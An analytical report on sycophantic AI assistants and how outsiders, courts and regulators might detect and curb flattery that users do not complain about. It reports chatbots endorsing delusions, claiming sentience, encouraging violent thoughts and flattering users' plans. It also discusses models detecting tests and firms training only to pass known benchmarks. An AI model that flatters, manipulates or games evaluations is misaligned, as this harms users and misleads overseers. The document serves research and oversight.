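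British operators often failed to act even on that obvious sign. Forrest and McHale report that operators incurred £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, typically for failing to assess customers who were losing large amounts. Operators also gave some of their heaviest customers VIP status as an incentive, until the Gambling Commission introduced rules to deter the practice. This shows that operators used spending records to court valuable customers. Someone losing heavily could easily have been addicted too, but the evidence doesn't show that operators knowingly chose people with an addiction.

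### Why operators gave up some of their best customers

In the early 2020s, the largest British operators began to give up revenue from heavy gamblers. Forrest and McHale cite figures from the regulator showing that the number of customers losing more than £500 a month fell by 8 percent. One operator cut high spenders' share of its income from 19 to 5 percent in three years. The operators' revenue fell by about 16 percent, which the regulator attributed to their decision to withdraw from riskier play.

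Forrest and McHale suggest two reasons the operators gave up so much, and both are pressure from the state rather than from customers. The regulator had begun imposing larger and more frequent fines in 2017, and between 2020 and 2022 the government was reviewing the law and seemed likely to demand strict checks on what customers could afford. Operators could hope for milder rules if they showed restraint first. No law yet required that restraint, so someone who trusts companies to correct themselves could point to it as a success. But the operators were protecting their reputation with politicians, who could take away most of their income, more than with gamblers.

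That pressure has continued. In July, Dawson (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* that the regulator would phase in checks on high-spending online customers. In September, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) called the partly self-regulatory system for advertising insufficient and recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising.

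Hurst and Lewis argue that strict rules drive customers to unlicensed sites, which have no stake limits or self-exclusion. Lewis said that one such site had emailed him on the morning of the hearing, advertising that it did not check customers' identity. Hurst described a broadcaster who opened an account and placed bets as "Little Bo Peep, age six". Both witnesses represent companies that would lose money under tighter rules, but the risk is real, and it limits how far a regulator can go without also acting against these sites.

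Most of the correction in Britain came from government action, which was slow and followed pressure from campaigners and researchers. The terminals kept their £100 maximum stake for four years after RSPH called for a £2 limit. For online slots, the government began its review in December 2020, proposed a stake limit in April 2023 and applied it in April 2025, nearly three decades after the first online casinos opened. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* that new gaming machines must have time and loss limits from June 2027 and show players their net position, but existing machines are exempt.

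Regulators also had an advantage in gambling that they would lack with AI assistants. A machine can enforce a maximum stake, and lowering that maximum reduces the most a person can lose in an hour. No comparable setting controls how much an assistant leaves out when it advises someone to open a second shop.

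## Who notices harm that satisfied users do not report?

British gambling campaigners could look up how many betting terminals there were and how much people lost on them. Nobody publishes such figures for bad advice from AI assistants, and the person who received it is often grateful. Other people can notice the harm only if they see the conversation or its effect on the user's life, and most see only one of these.

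| Third party | What they usually see | What they would see of the shop owner |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and friends | Changes in mood and behaviour | Enthusiasm, then a struggling shop |
| Clinicians | People ill enough to need treatment | Nothing, or stress after the shop fails |
| Support groups | People who already blame an assistant | Nothing, unless the owner does too |
| Journalists | Dramatic cases that someone reports to them | Nothing |
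| Employees | Internal figures and arguments | One of many satisfied customers |
| Outside testers | Answers to the questions they ask | Flattery, if they ask about a weak plan |

### People who see the effects

Relatives may notice that someone has stopped sleeping or talks only about a discovery made with ChatGPT. Some speak out, as Megan Garcia did after her son's death. But a shop owner excited about opening a second shop is behaving normally, so even a worried partner would have little reason to suspect the assistant.

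Clinicians see the most serious cases and can check for other causes. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and moved on to personal questions. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he could protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians before he entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving it, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

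Østergaard thinks the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The man's medical history makes this more plausible, but mania often first appears in early adulthood, and heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom of it as well as a cause. More cases would help. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a search of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. The search could find only patients who mentioned the chatbot to someone who then wrote it down. Psychologists are pressing for safeguards, according to the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026).

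Support groups can supply the conversations themselves. Moore and colleagues collected 19 people's chat logs, totalling 391,562 messages, from users and their families. Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. Journalists referred others after checking the events the logs described. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 percent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

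A support group can't find people who still believe what the chatbot told them. It is also unlikely to hear from someone who lost money on a bad lease and blames the economy instead of the chatbot.

Journalists have brought the most cases to public attention. The New York Times found nearly 50 mental health crises among ChatGPT users, and CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes other users' delusions. Such stories make news because they are extreme. A journalist who heard about the second shop would find a small business that couldn't pay its rent, which is too common to make news.

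Employees have the best view of what a company knows. OpenAI staff told the Times about internal objections to the GPT-4o update, much as Frances Haugen had revealed Facebook's research. Without the staff's accounts, outsiders might never have learned that anyone had objected before the launch.

### Who detects corporate fraud

Many people harmed by corporate fraud also don't report it, and economists have studied how it comes to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the exposure.

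Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Journalists exposed 13 percent, as did regulators from outside the financial markets. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, only 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues attribute these differences partly to who comes across evidence in their normal work. An employee may learn of a fraud without looking for it, whereas an outside lawyer has to search.

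Financial rewards also encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Without such a reward, employees risk more than they stand to gain by speaking out. Among employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. An AI company's employee who reported that the assistant flatters shop owners would face similar risks, and wouldn't qualify for this reward because the flattery takes no money from the government.

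These figures describe only frauds that someone exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the 2001 Enron scandal. About a fifth of large American public companies had been Andersen's clients and suddenly needed new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists and investors, had strong reasons to look closely. Earlier research suggested that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, so any extra frauds found among them would probably have stayed hidden under normal scrutiny.

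Suppose investigators expose fraud at 3 percent of the former Andersen clients and at 1 percent of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, investigators expose at most a third of it in normal times. The economists' best estimate from the real data was also about a third, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. The true share could be lower, because investigators probably missed some frauds even with the extra scrutiny.

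If a typical fraud lasted three years, this one-in-three chance of detection would be about 13 percent a year. For the patient firm in the earlier illustration, that is well above the 4 percent needed if exposure costs as much as it does for accounting fraud, but far below the 40 percent needed if it costs only as much as in the British cases.

People probably detect manipulation that pleases users less often than they detect corporate fraud. Public companies must publish accounts and pay auditors to check them, and when a fraud collapses, shareholders know they have lost money. No outsider routinely checks an assistant's advice, and a shop owner who loses money by following it may never connect the loss to the advice.

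### Grades in restaurant windows

If outsiders can't rely on someone coming forward, they can test the product and publish a score. Restaurant hygiene is a useful precedent because diners rarely see the kitchen. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors began issuing grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows.

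*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Hygiene scores had made no difference to a restaurant's revenue before the cards, but with them, an A brought in about 5 percent more than a B. Scores rose almost as much in cities where displaying the card was voluntary, though restaurants there may have expected it to become compulsory.

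The inspectors might simply have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent, which suggested that kitchens really were cleaner. After they published the study in 2003, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited the 20 percent figure.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) casts doubt on that figure. It extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the original study's data began, and admissions had been falling since 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, they found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed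 its grading.

Jin and Leslie replied that Los Angeles's grades might have made food safer across the region, but conceded that one of their statistical assumptions might not hold. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider such a wide effect implausible because the drop appeared throughout southern California in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of Los Angeles's restaurants. They think the end of the outbreak, which came mainly from one large egg ranch, explains the drop much better. Grades may still improve health elsewhere. After New York City introduced them in 2010, salmonella infections there fell by 5.3 percent a year compared with the rest of the state, according to the trade magazine Food Safety.

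Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so the Los Angeles study remains good evidence that sellers respond to published grades. But the hospital data were the main reason to believe that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. An AI company could similarly improve its sycophancy score by training on the kinds of questions in the test, without making its assistant more candid elsewhere. A good grade might also attract fewer customers to an AI company than to a restaurant, because diners want a clean kitchen, while many people like an agreeable assistant.

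### How outsiders test for flattery

Sycophancy is harder to score than hygiene because there is often no agreed right answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test that deals with this by comparing assistants with people. It checks for answers that protect users' self-image when those users need criticism or correction.

The researchers took 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered and sent each one to eight language models. GPT-4o then marked whether each answer, human or AI, showed certain behaviours, such as comforting the user without criticism or accepting a doubtful assumption in the question. To check these marks, three people labelled 750 examples, and GPT-4o's marks matched their majority view at least 83 percent of the time on each behaviour.

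The models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of answers, compared with 22 percent for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90 percent, compared with 60 percent for people. Framing is the measure closest to the shop owner's problem. If the owner asks how to negotiate a lease for the second shop, an assistant can give excellent advice about leases without questioning whether the shop should open. People also accepted the framing in most answers, so accepting it isn't always a fault, and the test is better for comparing assistants than for judging a single reply.

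A newer version of ELEPHANT adds a measure in which the tester describes a quarrel from one person's side, then from the other's. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other description the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The measure needs neither an AI judge nor a human answer for comparison, because an assistant that tells both of them they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself.

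In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the newer version on four models. They tested each model through its API, as most researchers do, and on the website that ordinary customers use. The table shows the share of results that counted as sycophantic across all four measures.

| Model | Through the API | On the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
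| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on the website than through the API, so researchers who use only the API may underestimate how sycophantic the models are for the public. This is a serious problem for the field because 96 percent of the 113 studies in a recent review relied mainly on APIs. But DeepSeek's model sided with both people in a quarrel 82 percent of the time through the API and only 43 percent on the website. Klem and Peters can't tell which website features caused the differences, though hidden instructions to be warm are a plausible cause.

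The totals also include responses that may be appropriate, such as telling someone that their feelings are understandable, which counts as validation. Tests can also disagree about which model is worst. An older version of Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures whether a model gives in on questions of fact. When results conflict like this, a company could truthfully advertise whichever one suited it.

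### A test built from real conversations

ELEPHANT's questions are single messages, but the people in the donated logs had talked to their chatbots for weeks. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the logs of 18 such people. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, in which a chatbot had shown at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user.

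The model under test reads a conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The researchers score that reply but don't add it to the conversation, so every model responds to the same original transcript at each turn. GPT-5.1 rates how strongly each reply shows the behaviour in question, from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the rating into a yes or no. This kind of scoring agreed with human labels about 78 percent of the time.

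| Replies | Support for delusions | Romantic or personal attachment | Help with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the percentages don't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use. They do show that OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and that models from different companies differ widely. Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment in 27.0 percent of replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

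When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. A test that begins with a fresh conversation would miss this increase.

It is hard to say how much companies have changed because of such tests. OpenAI's improvement followed lawsuits, press coverage and its own research as well as outside scores, and the scores can't show how much each contributed. The clearest sign of interest is that OpenAI and Google helped fund DelusionEval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell newer models than either study covers.

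Evaluation companies and government institutes could run similar tests before a model's release, if the developer gave them access. So far they seem to have done little to detect flattery. Surge AI's evaluators called GPT-4o a sycophantic friend and still slightly preferred it, which suggests that paying people to compare answers is not enough. The UK's AI Security Institute has contributed indirectly through Inspect, its free testing software, which DelusionEval runs on.

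### What the tests miss

Many tests use invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for example, used 16 scripted 12-turn conversations in which a user's delusions gradually deepen, and scored whether models confirmed the delusions, enabled harm or offered help. Invented users let researchers test situations too dangerous to create with real people. But researchers have to think of the situation first, and the donated logs were stranger and more personal than most invented conversations, and included a user writing as the prophet of a new church.

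Even tests based on real transcripts differ from real use, because ChatGPT can draw on what a user said months ago, while DelusionEval gives the model only the current conversation. This may be one reason GPT-4o behaved better in the test than the chatbots had in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Another is that the researchers had selected its worst moments. Memory could matter a great deal for the shop owner, since an assistant that has stored two years of hopes for a second shop can use them to give the answer that will please.

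Models may also detect that they are in a test. To protect the 18 users, the researchers replaced their names with invented ones. Some of these included professional titles that looked odd in casual conversation, and a model could use these as a clue.

Testers also depend on the companies. Klem and Peters had to build software that operated the consumer websites as a human visitor would, and a company can block such software or redesign its site at any time. The API gives testers more reliable access, but it may behave differently from the product most people use.

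### Better ways to look

Donated logs show what happened in real conversations, but the existing collections come from people who were harmed, so they can't show how common the harm is. A more representative collection would recruit ordinary users before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic estimated that about one Claude conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. If 1,000 volunteers each donated 100 conversations and resembled Claude's users, researchers could expect about 77 such cases, perhaps concentrated among a few people. Researchers would still need to protect the volunteers' privacy. Moore, Mock and colleagues found it infeasible to remove identifying details reliably from very long conversations, so they did not release those.

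Outsiders could learn more without reading private conversations if companies answered questions about them. For example, a researcher could ask how often an assistant that discussed a new shop also mentioned whether sales would cover the rent. The company could count these cases with the kind of automated classification that Anthropic used on Claude conversations. The researcher would have to trust the company's count, but could test it by holding a few hundred scripted conversations on a rare topic and checking whether the count included them.

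Neither method shows what happened to the user afterwards. To find out, researchers have to stay in touch with people for months. In the earlier example, regret differed by ten points between owners given flattering advice and owners given candid advice. A trial would need about 350 owners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If half of them stopped replying, it would have to start with at least 700 in each.

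A university could run this trial without a company's permission by giving its own instructions to a model through the API, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. To keep the trial ethical, it could compare an ordinary assistant with a more candid one, rather than give people advice that it expected to cost them their savings. Nobody would then receive worse advice than they would have got outside the trial.

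## Can law and regulation reach manipulation that users do not complain about?

A trial like that could show that flattering advice does harm, but someone with legal authority would still have to act on the result. Most lawsuits begin with a person who believes a product injured them, and the shop owner doesn't believe that. Regulators can open an inquiry without a complaint, and some rules bind a company in every conversation.

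| Legal tool | What sets it in motion | What it can do while the shop owner is content |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit for damages | An injured person or their family | Nothing |
| Inquiry by an authority | An official's decision, often after press reports | Obtain the company's tests, figures and internal messages |
| Standing duty | The law itself, from the day it applies | Require the company to test, warn or change the design, if somebody checks |

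### Lawsuits by users and families

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with GPT-4o. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. They allege that its memory, human manner and constant agreement made Adam dependent on it, and that OpenAI cut short safety testing to launch GPT-4o before a Google product. They also accuse OpenAI of negligence and of failing to warn users.

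OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

More people filed similar suits in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had worsened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations from only one side of each case.

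Two of the newer cases concern advice that the user apparently trusted. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Lawsuits can therefore address harm to satisfied users once it becomes physical and obvious, but the cause of a shop's failure is seldom as clear.

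### Proving that the flattery caused the harm

In a case like the Raines', the family has to show that something OpenAI could have designed differently was a substantial factor in the death. Adam's heavy use of ChatGPT isn't enough, because a distressed teenager might have used it heavily anyway. OpenAI's later models help show that a different design was possible, since GPT-5 scored much lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o and was still a saleable product, but they don't show what a less agreeable assistant would have changed for Adam.

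Chat logs give a family suing over an AI assistant much better evidence than it would have in a suit over a television programme or a social media feed. The logs record what the user was thinking, what the assistant answered and what the user decided next, often to the minute.

For more ordinary harm, every claim can fail for lack of proof of causation, even when flattery plainly does damage. Suppose that 100 owners get flattering advice and 40 of their shops fail, while 100 similar owners get candid advice and 30 of their shops fail. If flattery never rescues a shop, it caused ten of the 40 failures. Each of the 40 owners can show only a 25 percent chance that flattery caused the failure. A civil court requires proof that flattery more likely than not caused the failure, so on these figures alone all 40 would lose. The statistics would be enough only if more than 60 of the shops that got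 flattering advice failed.

An owner could do better than the average if the chat log showed that they raised serious doubts and the assistant answered each one with a reason to go ahead. But product liability law in the United States mostly covers injuries and damaged property, and courts are reluctant to extend it to lost money. In the laboratory experiment, liability transformed the market because every buyer with an untreated problem automatically got protection. The shop owner would need to suspect the assistant, find a lawyer, prove causation and persuade a court that liability covers lost savings.

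An authority has an easier task. It can act on the ten extra failures per hundred without identifying which ten they were.

### Inquiries that need no complaint

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they earn money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. These were the right questions to ask when users are content. However, such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

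The FTC opened a separate investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). It wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC has not said publicly that flattery is among its concerns, and an inquiry into incidents tends to begin with events that somebody noticed.

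The two halves of the FTC's general ban suit different evidence. A practice is deceptive if a company misleads customers about something that matters to them. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), a brief by four former chief technologists of federal agencies, sets out facts that could support a deception case. OpenAI instructed its models "don't be sycophantic" in its public Model Spec, but released the April 2025 update without testing it for sycophancy. Ten days earlier, it had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before launching a model. A court might still see the Model Spec as a statement of aims that customers neither read nor relied on.

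Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The test is well suited to manipulation that pleases users, because people can't avoid manipulation they don't recognise. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a small harm to a very large number of people can be substantial, though emotional distress alone normally isn't. The FTC would still have to measure the harm, and the company would probably hold the best evidence.

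Georgetown Law's brief suggests that an investigator could ask who approved the April update, how it scored on internal tests, what score would have stopped it, and whether OpenAI told users afterwards that they had received answers designed to validate them. The last question matters because such a notice would give some users a reason to complain. It might also lead the shop owner to recheck the figures before signing a lease, if it said that last month's business advice came from a version OpenAI withdrew for excessive praise.

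In December 2025, a bipartisan group of about 40 state attorneys general asked 13 AI companies for something similar. In their letter, they called on the companies to notify users who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs, test for such outputs before release, and allow audits by outsiders who could publish without the company's approval. They also asked the companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to respond.

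The letter created no new legal duties, but its signatories can sue under their states' consumer laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI the following month. Such lawsuits don't require a customer to complain first. But the attorneys general have mostly pursued harm to children, which is visible and unites voters. They have little to gain in an election from seeking more candid advice on matters like retail leases.

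### Rules that apply to every conversation

Several governments have gone further and written duties specifically for manipulative AI or for companion chatbots.

| Rule | Main duties | Date | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Do not use manipulative techniques that distort decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Applies from 2 February 2025 | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
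| New York's AI companion law | Detect signs of self-harm and refer users to crisis services; remind users at the start and at least every three hours that the companion isn't human | In force since 5 November 2025 | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | Publish and follow a suicide-prevention protocol; disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | In force since 1 January 2026 | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
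| EU Digital Fairness Act | Do not run manipulative interfaces; let users switch off addictive features | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The New York and California laws address real dangers, but neither limits flattery. The shop owner already knows the assistant is a machine, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, knowing this did not protect people from flattery. Both laws also define companions by their ability to sustain something like a personal relationship, and California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that part.

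California's law also depends partly on complaints, because its right to sue is limited to people who have suffered an injury. But from July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, so the state will have a figure to examine even if no user complains.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closer to the shop owner's problem. It applies to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

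The article can apply even if the company did not want this outcome, because it covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that an assistant can learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them, which suggests that the word "purposefully" in the article does not require the company to have intended manipulation. The guidelines also count financial loss as a possible harm, so the loss of a family's savings could qualify.

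An authority applying Article 5 can act before the shop fails, but it must show that failure was reasonably likely and that the owner would otherwise have decided differently, which again requires proving causation. A single answer that plays down the rent may not be enough. Evidence that the assistant regularly talked people out of sound doubts across thousands of conversations would be stronger. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it doesn't clearly cover loneliness or grief.

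China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for human-like AI services in a draft published on 27 December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from using emotional traps or misleading information to induce unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to let users leave without resistance, a rule that would have covered the goodbye tactics De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The ban on inducing unreasonable decisions fits the shop owner's case almost exactly. But the draft targeted services that offer emotional interaction, so an ordinary assistant giving business advice might fall outside it.

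Authorities can also act under laws written for other purposes. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million over its handling of personal data and its failure to check users' ages, violations that were easier to prove than manipulation.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. This would let the Commission enforce some of the rules itself, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

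*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A company could therefore break the law by manipulating people into continuing to use an assistant, even if they bought nothing. Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, so an authority could act before anyone was harmed. A court would have to decide whether an assistant's own words are part of its interface.

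Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, streaks and some AI interactions. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网 on leaked drafts, describes these interactions as ones that simulate a personal relationship to keep people engaged. The main remedy is to let users turn the features off. That may help someone who knows they spend too long with an AI companion, but people are unlikely to turn off advice they think is good.

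EU consumer law may not protect the shop owner, because it covers only people acting outside their trade or profession, and someone planning a second shop is acting within theirs. It might cover equally flattering advice from the same assistant about leaving a partner or buying a house. Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't have this gap, because it protects any person.

### Could Washington override the states?

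In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules. It can't cancel a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

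The order said that the proposed federal law should leave child-safety rules alone. California's reminders for minors would fit that exception more easily than New York's duties, which also protect adults. Rules on flattering advice to adults, which no state in the table has yet adopted, would be the most exposed to the federal law. The administration has also encouraged the industry to regulate itself. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed an accord to do so at the White House a day before news of the FTC's investigation.

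### Why fines need inspections

A fine of 6 percent of turnover deters a company only if somebody is likely to detect the offence. The patient firm in the earlier illustration gains 2 a year from flattery and would lose 5 percent of its profit if exposed, so it needs a detection rate of at least 21 percent to stay honest. If its turnover is 50, the maximum fine is 3, which raises the cost of exposure from 9.5 to 12.5 and lowers the required detection rate to 16 percent.

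If the actual detection rate is 2 percent, the fine would have to be about 90, nearly two years' turnover, to have the same effect. No legislature is likely to approve a fine that large for unwarranted praise. Raising the detection rate is more realistic, so the outside audits that the attorneys general requested could do more than a higher maximum fine.

Penalties can reduce detection if they depend on what a company knew. A lawyer might advise the company not to study flattery, since a damaging internal report could leak, as Facebook's research did, or become evidence in court. A legal duty to test for flattery would remove the option of not studying it. The law could also be more lenient with companies that find a problem, report it and fix it promptly.

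### Can a law define too much flattery?

Critics of the Digital Fairness Act say its terms are too vague to apply fairly. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that a rule against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. Before the proposal appeared, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law already dealt with these harms (European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*).

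Experience with existing law weakens the second argument. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, agrees that consumer law already prohibits deceptive design in many cases, but notes that the practices spread while regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports that the EU's consumer protection chief has cited data showing that 97 percent of popular platforms use such designs. The new EU proposal therefore lists ten banned practices, such as fake notifications and repeated requests to reverse a decision.

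A list works for buttons and notifications because an inspector can see them. The vagueness objection is much stronger for flattery, since no statute can specify how much praise a business plan deserves. A law could instead require an AI's answers to be consistent. An inspector can test this by presenting a quarrel from each side, as ELEPHANT does, or by presenting the same plan once as the user's own and once as a rival's. Neither test requires a judge to decide what good advice would have been.

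### Free speech and paternalism

A U.S. law dictating what assistants say about people's plans would probably conflict with the First Amendment. Courts haven't settled how far the amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. Even if the output has little protection, users have a right to receive information, and few people would want officials deciding which opinions an assistant may encourage.

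Rules about testing are easier to defend in court than rules about answers, because they leave the company free to choose what its assistant says. They still carry some legal risk. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish a sycophancy score could face a similar challenge. Rules that require short factual notices, such as a reminder that the user is talking to a machine, carry the least risk, but they do little about flattery.

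The paternalism objection is that adults should be free to choose agreeable company. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that enjoying a service doesn't mean we want companies constantly testing how to keep us using it longer than we intended. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. That is weak evidence of what the public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action.

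The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. For flattery, though, the default setting matters more than the option to change it. An assistant that was candid about important decisions unless the user asked for encouragement would still give the runner a pep talk, but it would also warn the shop owner about the rent. Merely adding an off switch to a settings menu would not produce that warning. Such a default would be far less intrusive than Britain's stake limits, which no gambler could opt out of.

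### Subtler flattery and protected incumbents

Companies could also respond to enforcement by training their assistants to flatter less on the regulator's questions, while leaving other answers unchanged. Sibony and colleagues describe a rule in the Digital Fairness Act against conduct that undermines compliance, but an authority would have to notice that the answers differed before it could use that rule.

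Regulators could change the questions for every inspection and draw some from recent conversations. They could also measure outcomes, as in the proposed trial with owners. A company can train its AI to pass a known test much more easily than it can help more of its users' shops survive.

Large companies can afford these requirements more easily than their rivals. A $1 million annual audit would take 0.002 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 percent at a start-up with $5 million. An established company might welcome such a rule and offer its own tests as the official standard. The usual answer is to exempt small firms. China's draft, for instance, required a security assessment only from services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

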